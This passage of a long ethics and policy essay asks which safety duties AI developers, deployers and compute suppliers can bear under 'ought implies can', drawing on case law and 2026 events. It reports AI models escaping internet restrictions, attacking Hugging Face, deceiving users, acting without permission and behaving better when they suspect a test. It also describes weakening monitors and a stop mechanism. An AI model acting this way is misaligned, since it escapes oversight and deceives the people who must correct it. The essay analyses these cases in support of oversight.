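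Estlund's test also leaves out how much an agent would lose by acting. A developer that says it "can't" delay a release because a competitor would overtake it is able to delay. Its argument is really that it would lose too much by delaying, or that delay would achieve too little. That argument might succeed, but the developer has to show how large the loss would be and compare it with the danger to the hospitals.

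### What agents can do only together

Suppose the old software has a flaw that only its supplier can repair, by writing an update that each hospital must install itself. Neither the supplier nor the hospital can remove the flaw alone, so each could argue that it has no duty to. If both arguments succeed, nobody has the duty, even though the two could easily remove the flaw together.

The ability version of the principle leads to this problem because neither the supplier nor the hospital can guarantee that the flaw is removed whatever the other does. This doesn't show that they are unable to remove it together. Even if they can, it doesn't follow that either could be required to remove it alone.

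One response is to give the duty to the supplier and the hospital jointly. This is easiest when they can make decisions together, for example through a contract or an industry body. But each can also take some steps alone. The supplier can write the update and tell hospitals about it, and a hospital can ask for the update and arrange a time to install it. Similarly, if one of Collins's five teenagers can't lift the bookcase off the child's foot alone, he should still take hold of it and call the others.

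However, one party's action may be pointless if the others will not do their part. A hospital that shuts down its records system for an update that never arrives has disrupted its work for nothing. It would be more reasonable to require the hospital to prepare, tell the supplier it is ready, and shut the system down once the update exists.

### Looking for a lesser duty

Some participants in Kurthy and colleagues' study proposed other duties when the original one was impossible. One thought that Walter should let Brown know and find someone else to go to the airport. Others said that the lifeguard should at least try to reach both swimmers, or that the playground worker should warn the children about the glass. Kurthy and colleagues treat these answers as a change of subject, since they don't show that anyone has a duty to do the impossible. But the answers are useful for assigning safety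 duties.

When an outcome is out of an actor's reach, the next step is to ask whether it could do something less.

| Lesser duty | An example in the hospital case | What the actor must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | The deployer gives the AI agent only the permissions it needs | Set the permissions |
| Investigate | The developer tests how the agent behaves when it meets an obstacle | Run the tests and understand the results |
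| Warn | The technician reports strange activity to other hospitals | Notice the activity and know whom to contact |
| Refrain | The developer holds back an agent that it can't make safe | Stop the release |
| Gain the ability | The hospital arranges emergency help from a security firm | Find and pay the firm |

"Ought implies can" applies to these duties, so a technician can't be obliged to report activity that the hospital can't detect. A lesser duty should also reduce the risk, and warning a supplier that never reads its messages would not reduce it.

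Those who can't make an activity safe can often still refrain from it. A developer may be right that it can't ensure its AI agent will never attack a hospital, but it can decide not to release the agent. The hospital has no such easy alternative, because it can't stop treating patients while it secures its network.

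## What can be required of frontier developers

A frontier developer could have a duty to ensure that its models are safe. It could also have a duty to hold a model back, by not training or releasing it, unless it has shown that the model is safe enough. The difference matters when a developer doesn't know how to make a model safe. In the hospital case, the developer might argue like this:

1. A developer has a duty to ensure that its AI agent is safe only if it is able to.
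2. No developer is able to ensure that an advanced AI agent is safe.
3. The developer therefore has no duty to ensure that its agent is safe.
4. The developer may therefore release the agent.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A surgeon who has never learned to transplant a heart has no duty to perform a successful transplant tonight, but that doesn't mean she may open a patient's chest and try.

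The duty to hold back requires the developer to make this statement true:

*Either the developer does not release the agent, or it has shown that the agent is safe enough.*

Developers can be required not to release an AI agent unless they can show that it is safe enough. They can always comply by not releasing it, so the duty passes even the strict test that whoever bears a duty must have a choice that guarantees the required result, whatever anyone else does. If a developer can't show that the agent is safe enough, the duty still applies, and withholding the agent is the only way left to fulfil it. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, gave companies the same advice, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

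The standard for developers has to be "safe enough", because nobody ever proves a product completely safe, and requiring that proof would keep everything off the market. What counts as safe enough depends on what could go wrong and on what people lose by waiting. A model that suggests recipes needs little evidence of safety, while an agent that can break into networks needs a great deal, even if it would also help hospitals find tumours earlier.

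### Why developers can't ensure safety

The second premise of the developer's argument is well supported. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Alignment, the work of making models do what people want, remains unsolved. OpenAI similarly concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

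Testing can't fill the gap. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that its agent breaks into an outside network in fewer than one in a million tasks. If each test is an independent trial, it needs about three million tests without a single break-in, because

0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 10 break-ins a day.

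The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests as in real use. AISI has found that frontier models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, passing all three million tests would be weak evidence of how it will behave for customers.

Developers can also monitor a model while it works, usually by having a second model review its actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

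*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) covers each stage of managing a risk, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unsolved problems by their source. Sometimes scientists don't agree on what works. Sometimes developers' practices conflict with established risk management, most of whose AI standards predate frontier models. In other cases, companies carry out accepted practices badly. Only the lack of scientific agreement is clearly a technical limit. A company that carries out an accepted practice badly could do it better now, so the principle that "ought implies can" does not excuse it.

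### Showing that a model is safe enough

In aviation and nuclear power, companies often use a document called a safety case to argue that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on the developer, as it does under the duty to hold back.

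| Part | What it might contain in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent collects data for business customers and can reach only approved websites |
| Objective | The yearly chance of a break-in that kills anyone is below a stated limit |
| Argument | The agent lacks the skill to break in, or safeguards would stop it, or it would not try |
| Evidence | Test results, and reports from outside experts who tried to defeat the safeguards |

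The easiest argument to make in a safety case is that a model lacks the skill to do serious harm. After the incidents of 2026, a developer can hardly make that argument about an agent that plans and acts on computer systems. The developer has to argue instead that the safeguards would hold or that the agent wouldn't try to do harm, and Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody knew how to establish either claim reliably for much more dangerous models. Critics of safety cases in other industries say that good ones are hard to write and review, so a poor one can give false assurance.

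A duty that began only at release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal work. Before training, there is no finished model to test, so the developer would have to show that it can contain whatever the training produces. OpenAI now relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage, keeps frontier training off the live internet, and has its strongest models continually try to escape. Once employees or customers use a model and it has wider access, safety depends more on how the model itself behaves.

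OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went a long way towards accepting the duty to hold back. In September 2026 the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration that nobody could yet meet, and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as in aviation. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. Requiring approval is better than no review, but it shouldn't reassure anyone very much until outsiders can read the arguments.

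### Evidence that developers can stop

OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the first halt, announced in August. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it made its research systems more secure. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The new security standards caused significant costs and delays. Extra monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

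In September, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run failed to stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

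*Control Room* describes a system that OpenAI has since built to stop such runs faster. Each research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs a model's output, the software that runs the model checks with the system whether the job still has permission. A stop order withdraws that permission, and the output ends within 35 seconds. The job's own code can't bypass the order, because the check happens outside it. If the system goes down, the models stop too.

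The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. Under the August procedures, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, so a dangerous run might continue for an hour before anyone gave the order to stop. A monitoring system can now give that order itself, which should help, but no such system can stop copies of a model that outsiders have downloaded.

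OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and would push ahead with a task without asking permission.

These events show that a frontier developer can stop, but they are much weaker evidence that one would stop if it had a lot to lose. The two announced pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the cancelled model's foundations in later models. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the cancelled model's predecessor was less than a month old and that Sam Altman attributed the cancellation to the normal course of business.

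In September, a training run that OpenAI had expected to stop automatically did not, and OpenAI discovered this only when it needed the run to stop. A duty to stop dangerous training is of little use unless developers must also build a way to stop it and check beforehand that it works.

### The argument from competition

Developers more often argue that stopping alone would be pointless. An Anthropic executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, thought it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". (Anthropic develops the Claude models.) Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Set out in full, the argument is:

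1. A developer has a duty to stop only if stopping would reduce the overall risk from AI.
2. If one developer stops, its competitors will continue.
3. If its competitors continue, the overall risk will be no lower.
4. No developer therefore has a duty to stop alone.

The first premise is doubtful on a rights-based account. The patients have a claim against this developer that its agent not break into their hospital, and that claim holds even if somebody else's agent might do the same, just as a burglar isn't excused because there are other burglars on the street. The premise is more plausible for dangers that come from the race itself, such as a general loss of human control over AI, where the total risk is what matters to everyone.

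There is some evidence for the second premise. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic held that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But that pause lasted only two weeks, so it is weak evidence of how competitors would respond to a long one. The premise is also partly self-fulfilling, since each company continues because it expects the others to.

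Whether the third premise holds depends on which developer stops. Suppose a careful developer competes with a careless one, and the chance of a catastrophe is as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Careless developer continues | Careless developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer continues** | 10% | 8% |
| **Careful developer stops** | 12% | 2% |

If the careless developer continues, the careful one makes things worse by stopping, because the careless one then leads the field. Anthropic has this case in mind. But the careless developer reduces the risk by stopping, whatever the other does. So only the more careful company has this excuse for continuing, and nearly every company can persuade itself that it is the careful one.

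Even for the careful developer, the argument that stopping alone is futile justifies only continuing to train. It doesn't justify skipping tests or releasing an agent that has attacked networks, because a developer can avoid both without stopping training. The table also shows that the two companies could reduce the risk from 10% to 2% by stopping together, so if stopping alone is futile, they have a reason to seek an agreement.

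### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) reports that safeguards for its existing models had proved practical, but that those for much more capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic's models had enough biological knowledge to pass most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk of their helping to make weapons was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a set level of capability would persuade governments and competitors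 to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people.

None of this shows that Anthropic can't pause. A developer that can't defend its model against state hackers can still decline to train it, and under the duty to hold back, an ambiguous test result counts against release. Anthropic did adopt safeguards as a precaution when results were ambiguous. Its case for dropping the commitment rests on competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) openly argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

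The new policy replaced the general commitment with narrower promises. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all its competitors at that level had contained the catastrophic risks, and its own safeguards fell short of theirs. This second promise, to match others, could be a useful step towards an agreement. But it would not take effect if even one of those competitors were careless, and if every company made the same promise, each might wait for the others to go first.

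Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that, from the policy's second version, the old commitment had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

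Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Because a pause is expensive, it would also have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act. If the company instead publishes a report acknowledging a high risk and carries on, that will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

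On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Keeping an old promise with an escape clause would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. This is a fair defence of changing the document, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had no duty to pause, since a company can be honest about not intending to do what it ought to do.

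### A joint duty to reach an agreement

If developers can greatly reduce a risk together but not separately, they may have a joint duty to do so. Philosophers disagree about whether companies with no common leadership can have such a duty. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), argues that several agents can hold an obligation together without forming an organisation, as two strangers might if it takes both of them to lift a car off an injured cyclist. Collins, in *Group Duties* (2019), argues that a group can have duties only if it can make decisions as a group. On her view, "the AI industry" has no duties, but each company can have its own duty to take steps towards the shared result and to respond to the steps others take.

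A developer would receive much the same instructions from either philosopher. It can't end its inquiry with "stopping alone is futile". It has to find out whether the others would stop too, and make it easier for them to agree. For example, it could

- publish the conditions under which it would pause,
- let outsiders check whether it has paused,
- answer a competitor's pause with restraint of its own, and
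- support laws that would bind every developer, itself included.

A company can do each of these alone, so the principle that "ought implies can" doesn't rule out requiring them. They also provide a test of good faith. If a company says competition keeps it from pausing, then lobbies against rules that would make all its competitors pause, it undermines its own excuse. Williams and Freund apply a mild version of this test to Anthropic. They argue that if collective action is the problem, the company should push harder for regulation than it has, though they accept that the politics are difficult.

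Developers can start to show restraint without a treaty. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic release no new top-level model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own top model or another company caught up. Anthropic would have risked little because it was ahead. In the same post, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

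The kind of agreement needed depends on the companies' motives. If each wants to stop as long as the others do, reliable information about what the others are doing may be enough. If each would rather carry on while the others stop, because it would win their customers, the agreement needs penalties. Frontier developers probably have some of both motives, which is one reason to involve governments. Another is that companies that agree among themselves to delay products may run into competition law.

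### Proposals for setting the pace

Several proposals in 2026 were meant to make this kind of agreement possible. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Inquirer describes the letter as a call for a coordinated slowdown, but it was mainly a request to make coordination possible, which a joint duty would require first.

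Twenty-two scientists and other experts, including senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, asked policymakers in September to put auditors inside frontier companies and set concrete safety requirements, according to PYMNTS.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The power to block training would make holding back a legal duty for every developer in the country, so none could object that its American competitors were carrying on, though developers abroad wouldn't be bound. Axios reported in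 *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. That is a reasonable suspicion of any company that writes its own regulations, but it would apply to almost any rule, good or bad, that only rich developers can afford to follow.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal at the end of November. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

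Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Using it as the measure would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text. Every company could comply with an agreement based on a poor measure while the danger grew.

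### What the law requires

Binding rules already exist, though they are more modest than these proposals. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main American ones.

| Law | Main requirements for large developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
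| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 |

A safety framework is a company's plan for finding and managing severe risks. Other companies copied Anthropic's original policy, and legislatures later began to require such plans. Anthropic counts these laws as a success for its policy.

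Almost all of these requirements are duties of conduct. A developer has to write, publish, report and submit to an audit, all of which it can do without knowing how to make a model safe. None of the requirements demands that no harm occur. That makes them easy to defend against the objection that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. It also makes them weak, because a developer could meet every American requirement in the table and still release an agent that it hadn't shown to be safe enough.

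SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so much of what the law requires depends on what the developer writes. This makes vague promises safer for the developer than exact ones. Anthropic's change of policy shows how quickly a company can narrow its promises, even one that had led the way in making them.

The European rules are closer to the duty to hold back. Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs commits to proceed with a model only if it judges the most serious risks acceptable. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders, in a letter to the British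 prime minister published on 30 November, warned more generally that developers set their own level of acceptable risk and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to it.

A law could close much of this gap without requiring anything impossible by forbidding a developer to train or release certain models until an independent reviewer had accepted its safety case. This would still regulate conduct, since the developer could always comply by waiting, but permission to proceed would depend on evidence about the outcome.

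### Regulating the company or the model

Any such law has to specify whom it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it should cover large developers as companies, and shouldn't be triggered by the properties of particular models. Its main example of model-based regulation is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take reasonable care to avoid disasters.

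Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models get much of their ability from the computing power they use while answering, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. This objection to the threshold resembles Kaplan's point about perplexity.

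The amount of training is also hard to define. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after its release, does all its later activity count as training? Regulators could answer these questions, but each answer would give developers a new way to stay just under the limit, and different states might choose different answers.

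Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. This would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. The rules would concern much of what these firms do, including how they protect their research secrets and whether they watch for sabotage by their staff.

The events of 2026 support this approach. The attack on Hugging Face came from a model in internal use, and the failed stop in September was a fault in the company's research systems. A regulator that examined only finished models would have missed the source of both problems. The duties that developers can most clearly fulfil, such as keeping a working stop system and authorising staff to use it, also belong to the company and outlast any one model.

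A spending threshold would miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by building on one that a larger developer has let anyone download. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for some rules about models and their uses alongside rules for companies.

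## When supplying chips or computing power makes a firm share responsibility

In the hospital case, the chip maker and the cloud provider didn't give the AI agent any task or want anyone to be harmed, but they supplied what the developer needed to build the agent. If that makes them partly responsible for what the developer does, they have a safety duty before they supply anything, which might be to refuse or to set conditions. Whether they could detect a dangerous customer is a separate question.

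### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

Moral philosophers have traditionally distinguished doing harm from allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's 2016 book *Responding to Global Poverty* adds a third category, enabling harm. Suppose a cart stands at the top of a hill and somebody is lying at the bottom. A person who pushes the cart does harm. If the cart is already rolling, a person allows harm by not stopping it when they could, and enables harm by removing a rock that would have stopped it.

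Supplying chips is most like taking away the rock, because it removes an obstacle but leaves what happens next to the developer. In a 2014 study with Matthew Lindauer, Barry and Øverland found that people also treat enabling as a distinct category when deciding who owes compensation. Enabling harm usually seems worse than allowing it and less bad than doing it. If that is right, a supplier should give up more to avoid contributing to a break-in than a bystander should to prevent one.

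A supplier that enabled harm may not have done anything wrong. A shop that sells a kitchen knife enables a stabbing if the buyer turns out to be a murderer, but hardly anyone would blame the shop.

### Complicity

A supplier is complicit if it shares responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a group's project are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part makes no difference. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not taken part. On this view, a chip maker that sells to anyone is probably not complicit, because it isn't taking part in the developer's project. A cloud provider that plans a data centre with the developer to train the developer's next model might be complicit.

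In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold that an agent is complicit if it voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knows, or should know, that it is doing so. The agent need not share the wrongdoer's aim. Complicity is worse if the wrong is grave or the contribution large, and worse still if the contributor wants the wrongdoer to succeed. On this account, a cloud provider that disapproves of a careless customer but keeps renting it computing power could be complicit.

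Under both accounts, a supplier can be complicit only if someone else has done wrong. Nobody in the hospital case intended the break-in, so the wrong would have to be something like the developer releasing an agent it hadn't properly tested. If everyone further down the chain had taken reasonable care and the agent had broken in anyway, the suppliers would have enabled harm without being complicit in a wrong.

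### Four conditions

A supplier's share of the responsibility clearly depends on what it knew. Suppose the chip maker sold its processors through a distributor three years ago and has never heard of the developer. Now suppose the cloud provider's engineers, while helping with the training run, saw test results in which the agent attacked other networks, and the provider then rented the developer more capacity for the release. It is harder to judge a provider that knows only that a few of its 10,000 customers are probably careless.

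In the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a case about music piracy, Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that the law can treat sufficiently strong knowledge as intent. Her example was someone who gives a person a gun, knowing with certainty that the person will shoot somebody. Suppliers of computing power will rarely be that certain. But a safety duty can require much less of them than refusing a customer, so it can apply when they know less. A one-in-10 chance that a customer's AI agent will break into hospital systems is enough reason to ask for the agent's test results before renting the customer computing power.

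*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. The argument is aimed at those who deploy agents, but it could also answer a supplier who objects that nobody could have predicted this particular break-in. The paper also reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its safeguards, after the Hugging Face attack and other alleged cyberattacks. Those claims are unproven, but they put any firm that rents computing power to frontier developers on notice.

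A supplier's responsibility also depends on how specific its product is to the harm. Software that only breaks into hospitals has no innocent buyers, while electricity has millions. Chips are closer to electricity, since the same processors can train an agent or forecast a hurricane. A data centre that a provider builds to one developer's specifications is highly specific to training frontier models but not to attacking hospitals, so the custom design doesn't make supplying it wrong. But a firm that builds to order learns a good deal about its customer, and has less excuse for not knowing what the customer is doing.

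Suppliers often say that if they had refused, a competitor would have made the sale. This is a poor defence against blame, because if five cloud providers would all have rented to the developer, it would clear every one of them, including the one that did. Whether a competitor would have stepped in matters more for a safety duty, which exists to prevent harm. A refusal might delay the developer by only an afternoon if a competitor has idle machines, but if every large data centre is full for the next year, it might delay the agent long enough for proper testing.

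The supplier may also be wrong that a competitor would serve the customer if it refused. Sotomayor imagined a customer who asks for an internet connection because the town's "more scrupulous" provider has cut him off after years of piracy. The second provider can hardly claim that its competitor would have served him.

Finally, a supplier's responsibility depends on whether it keeps supplying the customer after the first sale. A cloud provider that rents by the month decides every month whether to continue, while a chip maker that sells processors outright decides only once. Suppose the agent breaks into the first hospital on 3 May, and the provider finds out on 4 May that the agent is running on its machines. From then on, the provider is knowingly supplying the means to attack the other 999, and its earlier ignorance is no defence. This is the clearest moral difference between the two kinds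 of supplier, although a chip maker that keeps repairing and updating a customer's machines is partly in the provider's position.

### The customer's free choice

An old objection to holding suppliers responsible is that the developer was free to test its agent and chose not to, so responsibility stops with the developer. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a version of this objection in *Causation in the Law* (1959). On their view, if one person creates an opportunity and another freely and deliberately uses it to do harm, the second person's act breaks the causal chain. For example, someone who leaves a ladder in the garden has not caused the burglary if a thief uses it to break in.

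The objection explains why a supplier may normally assume that its customers will behave decently, since a firm that had to answer for every later choice could sell nothing. But the objection is weak when the later choice is what made the supply dangerous. Someone who gives a gun to a known killer can't excuse themselves by saying that the killer chose freely, because that choice is what they should have worried about. Two people can also both be fully responsible for one death, so blaming the killer doesn't reduce the blame on the person who provided the gun.

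Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't really fit the hospital case. It covers people who mean to do harm, and the developer was careless. The agent broke in, but AI systems can't choose in the relevant sense, so its conduct wasn't a free human choice. The objection would be much stronger if a criminal had rented the computing power and planned the attack.

### What American courts have decided

American courts have recently considered several suppliers of products with both good and bad uses. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because ISIS used their platforms to recruit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), according to the official summary on Justia. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment and dealt with it at arm's length, as they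 did with billions of other users. The relatives had identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal ends. The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff who shows less of one must show more of the other.

Two years later the Court unanimously dismissed Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers, which sold through independent distributors, knew which dealers were breaking the law.

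Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case in which the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or 300 times as much morphine. It had also offered him discounts on his largest orders, and the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

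The gun ruling is less relevant to chip makers than it seems, because a federal statute protects gun manufacturers, but not chip makers, from most lawsuits over other people's crimes. Mexico therefore couldn't win by showing negligence and had to argue that the gun manufacturers were accomplices.

The ruling also relied on a distinction between acting and failing to act. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), objects that almost anyone can redescribe one as the other. For example, a driver who runs somebody over could be described as having "failed to brake". A company with a long sales record can present its next sale to a bad customer as carrying on as before. A cloud provider could likewise call another month's service a failure to disconnect the customer.

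Over about two years, the music companies in *Cox* sent the internet provider 163,148 notices of piracy on its customers' connections. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy in that time, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. The law professor Tyler Ochoa thinks this seems to abandon an older test, under which a provider was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it (*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, rejected the majority's rule but agreed on the result, because Cox knew which connections were used for piracy but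 not who was using them.

Only the fourth case concerned AI. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. She sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google, which had supplied it with cloud services and chips. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the main claims against Google. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She alleged that Google's own researchers had warned about this kind of model, that Google had refused to release one itself, and that its engineers then left to found Character Technologies, which released one.

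The judge accepted two routes to liability. Google might have aided and abetted the developer because, unlike Twitter, it had tailored its services to the developer's needs. It might also be liable as a component maker, even without knowing of the danger, if it had substantially participated in building its technology into a defective product.

Google denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the facts might have looked quite different once Google could present evidence, for instance about safety improvements after 2021. No court reached that stage. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle five such cases, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up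 Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

| Case | Did the supplier know of the particular wrong? | Did it favour or adapt to the customer? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
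| *Direct Sales* | Yes | Yes, with discounts and sales pressure | Convicted |
| *Taamneh* | No, only that ISIS used the platforms | No | Not liable |
| *Smith & Wesson* | No, only that some dealers broke the law | No | Not liable |
| *Cox* | It knew the connections but not the people | No | Not liable |
| *Garcia* | Yes, as alleged | Yes, as alleged | Settled before trial |

Knowledge and special treatment occurred together in these cases, so the cases don't show how a court would treat a supplier that knew everything but sold only its standard product. None was decided on whether a competitor would have supplied the buyer instead.

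### Where law and morality may differ

These cases were mostly about whether a supplier was an accomplice. American law usually requires an accomplice to have something close to a wish for the wrong to succeed, but a supplier can have a safety duty without that intent. The Court said in *Taamneh* that even if the platforms had a duty to remove ISIS, neglecting it would not have made them accomplices to the attack. A cloud provider could likewise break a safety duty without being an accomplice.

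Judges also have reasons for restraint that don't apply to moral argument. Jackson wrote in the gun case that Congress wanted legislatures, not courts, to decide the industry's duties. A legislature could accept all these rulings and still require cloud providers to check what their largest customers are training.

The seriousness of the harm also matters. Cox's inaction allowed people to copy songs. If an internet provider had received 163,148 notices that its customers' connections were being used to attack hospitals, few people would think that disconnecting 32 customers was enough, whatever copyright law says.

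### Whether suppliers' duties are misplaced

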